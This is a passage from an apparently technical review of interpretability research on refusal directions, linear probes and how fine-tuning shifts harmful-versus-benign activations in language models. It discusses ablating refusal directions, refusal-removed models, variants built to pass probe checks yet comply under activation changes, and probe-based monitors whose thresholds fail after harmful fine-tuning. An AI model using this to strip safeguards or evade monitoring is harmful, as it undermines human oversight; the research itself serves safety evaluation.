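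Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety-derived direction in Gemma, the model refused at most 15% of the previously refused prompts in each safety category and in XSTest. It still refused 34% to 45% in the four categories of requests that it couldn't properly fulfil. The direction therefore contributed to many refusals but wasn't necessary for all of them.

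The researchers conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core and that each adds components of its own. An analysis with sparse autoencoders also supports this, but its published counts are inconsistent. At layer 20, 893 features reportedly appear in all eleven lists of the 1,000 most important features, yet two of those lists share only 767.

### Averaging over many kinds of risk

These results matter for any direction computed from a mixture of risks. If the high-risk prompts contain $K$ kinds of risk in equal numbers, and kind $k$ shifts the activations by $r_k$, then apart from wording and noise the difference in means is

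$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

When all the shifts have the same length and every pair has cosine $c$, the cosine between the average and each shift is

$$\cos(\bar r, r_k) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)c}{K}}$$

Four perpendicular shifts of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. Ablating the average would leave 87% of each shift's length, so the model might keep refusing, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the difference. For eleven shifts of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.5, a typical value in Gemma, the cosine with the average is 0.74, and 67% of each shift's length remains.

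Joad and colleagues also tested averages over their eleven kinds of prompt, using three prompts of each kind and repeating the draw five times. Ablating the resulting direction stopped an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 46% in Gemma. In Gemma, no direction from a single kind had stopped more than 14%, which supports the idea of a shared component. But in Qwen the result ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts the draw had selected. (The paper's summary table gives 70% to 87% for a mixed direction, but its detailed tables attribute those figures to other selections of prompts.)

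In the running example, the 100 high-risk prompts might include 25 each about poisoning, deliberate overdose, forged prescriptions and secretly sedating someone. If medical fine-tuning removed the shift for poisoning and left the other three intact, the average would lose the contribution of only 25 of its 100 prompts, and the researcher might miss the change. Computing a separate direction for each kind would reveal it, though each estimate would be noisier with only 25 prompts. The researcher should also steer at strengths that keep refusal rates well below 100%, so that differences between the directions remain visible.

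### A readable direction that didn't change choices

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, May 2026) describes a case in which reading succeeded but steering didn't. The study was about financial risk-taking, and neither class of prompts was harmful. It drew on the realization effect, a finding in behavioural economics that people take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. The researchers wrote matched prompts in which a gain or loss was either open or settled, in settings such as investing, reimbursements and casinos.

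They ran 756 pairs through Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, and computed the difference in means at layer 18. They then kept the direction fixed and checked how often the settled version of a new pair scored higher than the open one:

| Prompts | Pairs | Settled version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs of the same type | 756 | 91.1% |
| Pairs asking for a bet or investment choice | 324 | 80.6% |
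| New pairs written by DeepSeek, same type | 28 | 92.9% |
| New pairs written by DeepSeek, asking for a choice | 12 | 75.0% |

These are comparisons within pairs, so the AUROC could be lower. They still show that the direction carried information about whether an outcome was settled, even in prompts that a different author wrote.

In the behavioural test, the model had to return two integers for each of 648 prompts, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Before any steering, a prompt's score along the direction seemed to predict the wager, which was 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the score. Controlling for the setting, the amount and other features of the prompt reduced this difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in score and the change in wager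 was only 0.07.

Steering produced no clear effect at any of five strengths. The median change in both answers was zero throughout, and the mean wager rose slightly whichever way the researchers steered:

| Steering strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
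| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering is an unlikely explanation, because steering with the opposite sign should then have produced at least a small reversal. But the other changes that steering causes could easily hide a very small effect. The average difference in score between the two versions was 137 on the 324 pairs asking for a choice and 417 on the pairs used to fit the direction. If the steering strengths are in the same units, most of them were smaller than the natural difference. The researchers also steered only the last token, at a single layer.

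Problems with the output format also meant that only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave answers that could be compared with and without steering. The study has no random-direction control and no confidence intervals for the steering effects, so it is unclear what size of effect it could have detected.

The researchers also asked the model to classify each outcome as settled or on paper. Without steering, it was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. Steering towards "settled" by 100 raised the share of prompts it classified that way from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This result is only suggestive, because some prompts contained the instruction twice and the direction was fitted to all the pairs. Still, it fits the idea that the direction slightly affects judgements about the outcome but not the bet.

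The study is good evidence that a direction can classify new prompts accurately without controlling a related choice. Gemma could still use the information at another layer or in another form.

### Two models with the same probe scores

A probe may also fail to distinguish two models that respond very differently to intervention. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, June 2026) showed this with three small open-weight chat models and a variant of each. The variants refused harmful requests in ordinary use but were built to comply after a small change to their activations.

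The probe was a logistic classifier trained on the original model to distinguish refusals from compliant answers to the same harmful prompts. Its AUROC on held-out replies was almost exactly 1 for both the originals and the variants. Each cell in the table lists the original model's figure first, then the variant's. The probe gap is the average probe score on compliant replies minus the average on refusals.

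| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gap | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Harmful requests answered normally | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Answered when steered | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Answered after an optimised change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |

The steering vector was 6% as long as the average activation, and random vectors of that length had little or no effect. But the variants were built to respond to this vector, so the last row is more independent evidence. In that test, an algorithm searched for an effective change at the same layer without access to the vector. Random changes of the same size led to harmful answers in at most 12% of cases. Patching the variant's activations into the original model also increased harmful replies in all three families.

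The probe failed because it read activations averaged over the tokens of the reply, where a refusal and a compliant answer contain different words. It could therefore score both models correctly from the text without measuring how close either was to complying. The activations did differ at the last token of the prompt, where the variants' middle-layer activations resembled those of an openly harmful model. The study is a reason to be cautious about this kind of probe, but another way of reading the activations might have distinguished the models.

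Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran similar interventions on four released safety-trained models, and only in Qwen2.5-7B did intervening on the harmful direction have a different effect from intervening on a random one. That model complied on 16 of 60 prompts instead of 8. In the running example, then, an unchanged AUROC after medical fine-tuning wouldn't show that the model still responds to risk in the same way.

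When the scores do change, an intervention can test whether the change matters. Meng and colleagues studied models that had received two safety, privacy or fairness updates in sequence. To test whether an update worked through a particular direction $\hat u$, they reset the component along it to its value before the update:

$$h_{\text{after}} \leftarrow h_{\text{after}} - \hat u\left[\hat u \cdot (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})\right]$$

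If the component was 2 before the update and 6 afterwards, the formula returns it to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation at that layer unchanged. A rise in the risk score would suggest that the update's protection partly depended on the change. In some of 11 selected cases, the researchers found that the second update had weakened the first update's protection and pushed the activations back along directions that supported it.

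The same method works in reverse for the running example. If medical fine-tuning lowered both the component along a risk direction and the refusal rate, the researcher could restore the starting model's component in the fine-tuned model and measure the refusal rate again. Restoring the component along several other directions, with changes of similar size, would show whether any recovery in refusals was specific to the risk direction.

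## Comparing the two classes before and after fine-tuning

The researcher in the running example runs the same 200 prompts through the starting model and the fine-tuned model to find out whether medical fine-tuning has changed how activations differ between high-risk and low-risk prompts. This gives four sets of activations, one for each class in each model. Some published comparisons leave out one class, and others reduce all four sets to a single number, which partly explains why they disagree about what fine-tuning does.

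### Four averages

Suppose the researcher scores every prompt in both models along one direction. Let $m_H$ and $m_L$ be the average scores of the high-risk and low-risk prompts, with S for the starting model and F for the fine-tuned one. The change in the gap between the classes is a difference of differences:

$$D = (m_H^F - m_L^F) - (m_H^S - m_L^S) = (m_H^F - m_H^S) - (m_L^F - m_L^S)$$

The right-hand side shows that $D$ is also how much more the scores moved on high-risk prompts than on low-risk ones. If fine-tuning shifts every score by the same amount, $D$ is zero.

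In the following constructed example, the standard deviation within each class is 1 in both models:

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk average | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Low-risk average | 0.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

After fine-tuning, the average score on high-risk prompts fell from 3.0 to 1.2, but the low-risk average fell almost as far, so the gap between them is nearly the same. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC is about 0.98 in both models. A researcher who looked only at the high-risk prompts might wrongly conclude that most of the risk signal had disappeared.

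The old threshold nevertheless works much less well after fine-tuning. In the starting model, a threshold of 1.5 lies halfway between the two class averages and classifies 93% of prompts correctly. In the fine-tuned model, the same threshold flags only 38% of high-risk prompts and almost no low-risk ones, so accuracy falls to about 69%. Moving the threshold to −0.2, the new halfway point, raises accuracy to 92%.

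A developer who has only low-risk prompts could reset the threshold to the 95th percentile of the new low-risk scores, about 0.04. This would flag 88% of high-risk prompts and 5% of low-risk ones.

Running the same prompts through both models makes $D$ much more precise. If the researcher used different prompts for each model, with 100 per class, the standard error of $D$ would be 0.2, as large as the change. The standard error would fall to 0.06 if both models received the same prompts and the correlation between a prompt's two scores was 0.9. The bootstrap must therefore keep each prompt's two scores together.

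The researcher should report both $D$ and d′ for each model, because fine-tuning can change the scale of the activations, which affects $D$ but not d′.

### Frozen and refitted readouts

The example took the direction as given, but in practice the researcher has to choose which model to fit it on. The researcher can fit the direction and threshold on the starting model and apply them unchanged to the fine-tuned one (a frozen readout), or fit them again on the fine-tuned model (a refitted readout).

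To see why both are necessary, suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with standard deviation 1, and the class averages in the starting model differ by (3, 0). Two quite different changes give the same frozen result:

| Difference after fine-tuning | What happened | Frozen d′ (AUROC) | Refitted d′ (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | Half the separation disappeared | 1.5 (0.86) | 1.5 (0.86) |
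| (1.5, 2.6) | The difference rotated by 60° | 1.5 (0.86) | 3.0 (0.98) |

With the frozen readout alone, the researcher can't tell whether information was lost or the direction rotated. Refitting the readout distinguishes the two cases, but the refitted d′ alone would not reveal the rotation, because it is 3.0 both before and after fine-tuning. The researcher can measure the rotation as the angle between the old and new directions. Noise in the fitting prompts also rotates a fitted direction, so this angle needs a baseline, such as the angle between directions fitted to two halves of the prompts in the same model.

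Like the original probe, a refitted probe can rely on wording, so a high refitted AUROC is better evidence when the prompts in the two classes are closely matched.

Putting the measurements together narrows down the explanations:

| Frozen AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Refitted AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The old readout still works, although other directions may have changed |
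| High | Low | High | Scores shifted, so the threshold needs resetting |
| Low | Low | High | The difference rotated, or new noise appeared along the old direction |
| Low | Low | Low | A linear probe can no longer separate the classes well at this token and layer |
| High | Either | Low | The new fit failed, probably because it had too few prompts |

A low refitted AUROC doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, since another layer or token may still carry it. The combination in the last row suggests a fitting problem, because refitting could have produced the old direction. It can also occur if the researcher tests the frozen readout on the same prompts used to fit it.

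### Pretrained, chat and refusal-removed versions

In April 2026, Llorente-Saguer found a clear case of rotation by comparing three versions of each of four small models: the pretrained model, the chat model, and a community version of the chat model with the refusal direction edited out of its weights. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, using the maximum of each activation dimension across the tokens.

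Directions from the pretrained model usually worked almost as well in the chat model as refitted ones. In three of the four families, the difference in means rotated by 17° to 39° between the two versions, and the pretrained direction's AUROC was at most 0.010 below that of the refitted direction. In Gemma 3, the rotation was 73°, and the AUROC was 0.922 with the pretrained direction and 0.979 after refitting, so the classes were still easy to separate, but the best direction was different.

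That drop would have been larger if the activations had varied equally in every direction. Rotating the difference by 73° would then have left only 29% of d′ along the old direction, for an AUROC of about 0.72. The activations must have varied less along the old direction than along the new one, which partly made up for the smaller gap between the classes. Even so, at a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor using the frozen direction would have caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the Gemma chat model, compared with 75% for the refitted direction.

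Removing refusal had much less effect on the separation. When Llorente-Saguer applied frozen directions from the chat models to the refusal-removed versions, AUROC fell by at most 0.003. The paper also reports 0.003 as the largest AUROC gap between the two versions when each has its own direction, but its detailed tables show larger, though still small, gaps of up to 0.007 for the optimised directions and 0.014 for the differences in means.

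The results have limited bearing on medical fine-tuning. Chat training uses far more data than a typical medical fine-tune, and removing refusal edited the weights directly, without further training. The readout also combined all the prompt's tokens, so it could have relied heavily on vocabulary that both versions process similarly.

### Thresholds after harmful fine-tuning

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* used patching experiments to locate the depth at which refusal could return, and also tested frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues fitted logistic probes to the last-token activations of six starting models at four depths. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to three fine-tuned versions of each model, all trained on 100 harmful examples, for a total of 72 tests.

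The researchers drew both classes of prompts from one collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. High-risk prompts had recorded answers that included responses flagged as unsafe, while low-risk prompts had only safe answers. The researchers avoided the usual comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca because word counts alone separated those two datasets with an AUROC of 0.992.

The frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, but in 49 of the 72 tests their accuracy at the old threshold was at most 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). The same thing happens in the constructed example, where the old threshold no longer works even though the prompts keep their order.

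The scores mostly moved towards "benign". When Lee and colleagues tested the old thresholds on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, accuracy was close to one third in many cases, which is the accuracy a probe would have if it classified every prompt as benign. After they reset each threshold using only benign prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. It improved in many cases but fell in a few.

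The AUROCs in the main test are probably too high, because the researchers scored the same 400 prompts they had used to fit the probes. A probe can memorise quirks of those prompts, and many of the quirks will remain when the same prompts pass through a closely related model. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the frozen probes reached an AUROC of 0.997, higher than the cross-validated maximum of 0.973 in the starting model.

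A second test on the Llama model fixed this problem by using separate prompts for fitting, calibration and testing. The frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a word-count classifier. Resetting the threshold raised average balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713. These results suggest that fine-tuning weakened the ranking as well as shifting the threshold. It is unclear how much of the weaker ranking came from lost information and how much from rotation, because no probes were refitted in the damaged models.

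### What pretrained models already separate

Pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B can already separate the two classes almost as well as their chat versions, so a high refitted AUROC after fine-tuning doesn't show that the effects of safety training have survived. In the three pretrained models that Lee and colleagues tested, AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat versions.

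The difference between the base and chat models looks larger on a d′ scale. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROCs of 0.944 (base) and 0.972 (chat) at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B would correspond to d′ values of about 2.2 and 2.7. Chat training would then have increased the separation between the two classes by about a fifth, but most of that separation would already have been present in the base model.

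This makes the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B a useful reference in the running example. If the refitted AUROC fell from 0.97 in the starting model to 0.94 in the medical one, medical training could have removed everything that chat training added to the separation, even though 0.94 would still look excellent. The researcher would need more than 100 prompts per class to be confident about this, since at that sample size an AUROC of 0.97 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.95 to 0.99.

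### Studies that found the harm signal largely intact

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, which they had obtained by steering the model away from refusal along its refusal direction. After fine-tuning, the model began to accept harmful instructions not in the training data, but its harm score at the last token of the request hardly changed, even as the number of training examples increased.

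That harm score is an average over all layers, which would dilute a change confined to some of them. For example, if all 32 layers of a model started with the same score and the last eight fell by half, the average would fall by only an eighth.

The published comparison also shows the score only for harmful prompts. Suppose the high-risk average stayed at 3.0 while the low-risk average rose from 0 to 2.0. With a standard deviation of 1, d′ would fall from 3 to 1 and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.76. The published result is therefore good evidence that harmful prompts didn't come to resemble harmless ones by this measure, but not that the gap between the classes stayed the same.

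Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal score at the end of the template. This is puzzling because the model's behaviour had changed and they had previously linked that score to refusal. Perhaps the fine-tuned model's later layers respond differently to much the same activations.

The other study to find the signal preserved, *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. It scored harmful requests at the last token of the prompt along a harm direction and a compliance direction. The compliance direction came from the difference between compliant and refusing answers.

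Their harm direction pointed from harmful to harmless prompts, so a higher score meant a request looked *less* harmful. This score rose slightly after fine-tuning, mainly from the middle layers onwards, while the compliance score rose much more. The researchers concluded that the model could still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to comply.

The two increases are hard to compare without knowing the spread along each direction. An increase of 0.3 would be large if the standard deviation were 0.1, whereas an increase of 2 would be modest if the standard deviation were 4. Because scores for harmful prompts alone couldn't show whether the two classes were still distinct, Zhang and colleagues also plotted both classes using principal component analysis, which projects activations onto the directions in which they vary most. Harmful and benign prompts formed clearly separate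 groups in both models.

Such plots are convincing evidence that some separation remained, but they can't show whether it had shrunk, because two groups look cleanly separated at a d′ of either 4 or 6.

### Studies that found less separation

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (January 2026) reported that fine-tuning reduced the separation between benign and malicious prompts across most layers. They mainly fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, by default on Alpaca data, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in. Separation fell further when the data contained more harmful examples. The harmful-response score was 3.1% after training on clean Alpaca data and 40.4% when 5% of the examples were harmful.

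They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and measured separation at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}} \rVert}{\text{average distance of prompts from their class average}}$$

This measure resembles d′, but its denominator includes the spread in every dimension instead of only the spread along the line between the class averages. It can therefore fall even when the classes remain just as easy to separate.

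Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with standard deviation 1, and the class averages are 2 apart. A typical prompt then lies about 64 from its class average, so $S$ is 2/64, or about 0.031, and d′ is 2. If fine-tuning raised the standard deviation to 1.5 in 4,000 dimensions that don't distinguish the classes, the typical distance would rise to about 95. $S$ would fall by a third, but d′ along the line between the class averages would still be 2.

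Tan and colleagues also generated replies directly from intermediate layers. From about layer 20 onwards, the starting model refused nearly all malicious prompts, while the fine-tuned models refused far fewer. This result measures only refusal, and a model that has learned to comply could refuse fewer prompts even if its activations still distinguished high-risk from low-risk ones.

Their repair method provides more direct evidence that the starting model's readouts are relevant to behaviour. They fitted a probe at each layer of the starting model, then adjusted how the fine-tuned model's weights and activations were rounded to eight bits, so that its activations on malicious prompts moved to the malicious side of those probes. With 5% harmful training data, this lowered the harmful-response score from 40.4% to 7.9%. But the repair doesn't identify what weakened refusal, because pushing activations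 in a suitable direction could restore it whatever the cause.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, come closest to the running example. They compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a medical fine-tune of it, running the same 200 AdvBench requests and 200 Alpaca instructions through both models. They computed d′ at layer 13 and the last prompt token along three directions: the starting model's refusal direction, the fine-tuned model's refusal direction, and a difference in means fitted to half of the prompts and scored on the other half.

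Separation between high-risk and low-risk prompts was lower in the medical model along all three directions. The drop in d′ along the medical model's own refusal direction makes it unlikely that the old difference rotated onto that direction, since d′ there should then have risen. A trained probe might still have found another direction with better separation.

The researchers then asked whether layer 13 itself had caused the change. If $W$ is one of the weight matrices that produce the layer's output, $x$ its input and $\hat r$ the direction, the contribution along $\hat r$ changes by

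$$\hat r \cdot W_S x_S - \hat r \cdot W_F x_F = \hat r \cdot (W_S - W_F)\,x_F + \hat r \cdot W_S\,(x_S - x_F)$$

The first term on the right comes from the changed weights and the second from the changed inputs. Along each refusal direction, the contribution on harmful prompts fell by about a quarter. Almost none of the fall came from the weights at layer 13, so the inputs from earlier layers must have changed. This analysis covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the contribution fell by the same amount on harmless ones.

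The medical model's behaviour makes the lower d′ harder to interpret. With ordinary decoding, it gave no harmful answers to 100 AdvBench requests, so it still handled such requests safely despite the reduced separation. But it gave unsafe answers to 29% of medical safety prompts, and 31% of attacks with optimised nonsense suffixes succeeded. Without the same figures for the starting model, it is unclear how much of this vulnerability came from medical training.

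The starting model's refusal direction also still affected behavior after fine-tuning. When Chhabra and colleagues changed the weights at layer 13 to strengthen that direction, the success rate of the suffix attacks fell from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the medical model's own refusal direction lowered it only to 25%.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The studies of fine-tuning differ in nearly every part of the comparison:

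| Study | Starting model and fine-tuning data | Token | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat model; 50–400 harmful examples | Last of the request | Harm score of harmful prompts, averaged over layers | Almost unchanged |
| Lee and colleagues | Six chat models; 100 harmful examples | Last | Frozen probe | Ranking mostly kept, threshold often useless |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7b-chat; Alpaca, with or without harmful examples | Average of all tokens | Distance between classes divided by overall spread | Lower in most layers |
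| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; benign instructions | Last of the prompt | Scores of harmful prompts, and plots of both classes | Classes still distinct |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat; medical text | Last of the prompt | d′ along three directions | Lower along all three |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the measures are converted into one another. A fall in d′ from 6 to 4 is substantial, but AUROC falls only from above 0.999 to 0.998, and a plot would show two separate groups at either value. Chhabra and colleagues could therefore have found a real reduction of a kind that Zhang and colleagues' plots could not show. This is especially likely with AdvBench and Alpaca prompts because they are so easy to tell apart.

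The choice of token can explain some of the rest. At the end of the template, the difference between the classes has one part from harm and another from the coming refusal. Suppose these parts are perpendicular and each has a d′ of 3, which gives a combined d′ of 4.2. If fine-tuning removed the refusal part and left the harm part unchanged, d′ would fall to 3. This might explain some of the weaker ranking in Lee and colleagues' damaged models. It explains the medical model less well, because that model still gave no harmful answers to ordinary AdvBench requests, although its tendency to refuse could have weakened without changing those answers.

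Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Tan and colleagues, since both groups trained models on harmful examples. The results would be compatible if low-risk prompts had moved towards high-risk ones, if the overall spread of the activations had increased, or if the change had been largest at tokens before the end of the request. The four averages and the spread within each class would distinguish some of these explanations, but neither study reports them.

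There is good evidence that an old threshold can fail while the old direction still ranks prompts fairly well. Fine-tuning probably also narrows the gap between the classes in some models. How much it narrows is uncertain, because Tan and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues report lower separation using charts without exact values, and the medical result comes from one pair of models at one layer.

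The researcher in the running example can avoid most of these ambiguities with the 200 prompts already collected. In each round of cross-validation, they fit a direction and threshold on the starting model's activations and score the held-out prompts in both models. They also fit a second direction to the medical model's activations on the same training prompts to get the refitted result. They do this at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template, which gives four averages and two values of d′ for each readout.

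If the medical model's scores have shifted but $D$ is close to zero, a monitor built on the starting model needs a new threshold, but there is little reason to think medical training has weakened the risk signal. If both the frozen and refitted d′ have fallen, the separation between the two classes has probably shrunk at that token and layer. The researcher would still need control fine-tunes on unrelated data to tell whether the medical text caused this.

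## Separating a change about risk from the general effect of fine-tuning

In the constructed example, the gap between high-risk and low-risk prompts was 0.2 smaller in the medical model than in the starting model. Training on recipes might have shrunk it just as much, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations on all text, even text unrelated to the training data.

### Why activations move on unrelated text

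With LoRA, fine-tuning adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to the output of a weight matrix with input $x$. Inputs to a layer usually share a large common component $c$, and each differs from it by some smaller amount $u$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx = \frac{\alpha}{r}BAc + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAu$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, regardless of its subject or risk. Fine-tuning on medical data does nothing to keep this term small on prompts about other subjects.

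On high-risk prompts alone, this shift could be mistaken for a change in how the model handles risk. Comparing the two classes cancels the shift at the layer where it arises, but the shift can still change the gap between the classes in later layers, because each layer rescales its input to a standard length. For example, if activations have length 10 and the class averages are 2 apart, a constant shift of length 7.5, perpendicular to the activations, lengthens them to 12.5. After rescaling to length 1, the next layer receives a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.20. The rescaling leaves d′ unchanged at this point, but it may change what later layers add to the gap.

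Tan and colleagues measured a loss of separation after training on ordinary Alpaca data, which suggests that the general effect of fine-tuning matters in practice. Chhabra and colleagues compared one medical model with its starting model, and we can't tell from this comparison whether medical text caused the loss they found.

### What a narrow fine-tune leaves behind

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the shift on unrelated text directly. They ran 10,000 passages of general pretraining text through a fine-tuned model and its starting model, and subtracted the starting model's activations at the middle layer. They did this separately for each of the first five tokens and averaged over the passages:

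$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^F_j(x_i) - h^S_j(x_i)\right), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

The 33 fine-tuned models came from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or documents containing false facts about baking.

To interpret the differences, the researchers inserted them into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and type of training. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers also added the differences to the activations while the models answered everyday requests. The financial model then recommended high-growth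 stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI agent that saw these results and could try five prompts on the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, the agent identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. In the running example, the medical model's activations might therefore yield words like "dose" and "patient" on high-risk prompts. The researcher would have to check whether an article about football yields the same words before concluding that the model had become more sensitive to medical danger.

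Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they reset the component along $\bar\delta_j$ to its value in the starting model, as Meng and colleagues did with safety updates. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions of unrelated text got slightly worse, but only about as much as when the researchers reset other directions.

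Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. Adding just 4,000 unrelated samples to 40,000 documents about false facts clearly weakened them, and with equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. But the models trained on mixed data also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training on a wider specialist domain left traces of intermediate strength.

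Weaker learning may explain part of the reduction. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training so that models with and without mixed data showed the trained behaviour about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour using a language model trained to describe activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made this harder in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Mixing also doesn't hide the training data from every method. In *Diff Mining* (2026), comparing the models' output probabilities instead of their activations recovered more training-related tokens at every mixing ratio tested.

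The traces were usually weaker at later tokens, so the figures for the first five tokens may overstate the general shift at the end of the prompt. The researcher in the running example reads activations there, and so needs to measure the size of the shift at that position.

### A probe that recognised the adapter

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) shows how easily a general effect of fine-tuning can be mistaken for a specific one. Each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters had two LoRA versions, one trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. The study then used a logistic probe to try to distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

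In four of the five models, the AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers, and in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B, it reached 0.9997 at layer 23. Before fine-tuning, when only the text could differ between the classes, the same procedure gave maximum AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 across the models. These results alone do not establish that training on wrong answers created a strong internal signal of dishonesty.

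Zolfaghari then trained two control adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to that distinction. A probe told these adapters apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models. The near-perfect score for honesty is therefore not evidence of a signal about honesty. Shuffling the labels had given an AUROC of about 0.5, but this check couldn't have revealed the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the adapters.

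The AUROC can be this high even if the adapters barely change the activations. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the signal separating the honest and dishonest versions had a length of about 0.05, while the average activation had a length of about 31. A shift of 0.05 is easy to detect along a direction in which prompts vary by only 0.01.

Random initialisation may explain some of the fingerprint. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters that differed only in their random seed. Their weight corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.026, because the matrix $A$ starts at random values and changes little during training. The resulting changes in activations agreed poorly after one layer (0.355) but well at the layer used for the final task (0.860). Those models predicted brain activity, so the figures may not apply to chat models.

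Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from honesty, because the direction separating the two controls and the honest–dishonest direction had average cosines of only 0.02 to 0.05. But if each pair of adapters has its own fingerprint, the two directions could be nearly perpendicular even if both consisted entirely of fingerprints. Removing the control direction also raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error in its predicted probabilities, by 4% to 23%, so the two directions weren't completely separate.

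The tests on new questions don't settle the matter either. The honesty probe transferred almost perfectly to another question set in four models, but a probe that recognised the adapters would do the same. On paraphrased questions, the honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which suggests that it depended on wording. But Zolfaghari warns that this test may have used adapters trained with different settings. If the probe's direction came from the original adapters, the change of adapters could explain the drop instead.

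The control has some weaknesses. An early version had near-identical activations in both the training and test data, which Zolfaghari corrected before reporting the figures above. The control results for three seeds of Gemma-2-2B are identical to four decimal places, so they probably come from a single experiment. The results from the other four models are enough to support the conclusion.

### A score that benign fine-tuning didn't raise

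Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, seems to contradict this. The June 2026 preprint describes a way to detect harmful examples hidden in fine-tuning data. Parekh subtracted the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token of each prompt, used a sparse autoencoder to filter out features associated with style, and squared the length of what remained:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \mathrm{filter}\left(h^F(x) - h^S(x)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

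The AUROC measured how reliably these scores exceeded the scores from a clean, benign fine-tune. In the main experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 1.000 when harmful medical advice made up 1% to 20% of the training data. When Parekh trained on a benign legal persona or random tokens at the same rates, the AUROC was about 0.5.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Suppose one adapter shifts every activation by (3, 0) and another by (0, 3), and prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The two models' average activations are 4.2 apart, so a probe can tell the models apart with an AUROC of 0.999. But both adapters moved the activations equally far from the starting model, so $S$ is 9 for both, and an AUROC based on $S$ would be exactly 0.5.

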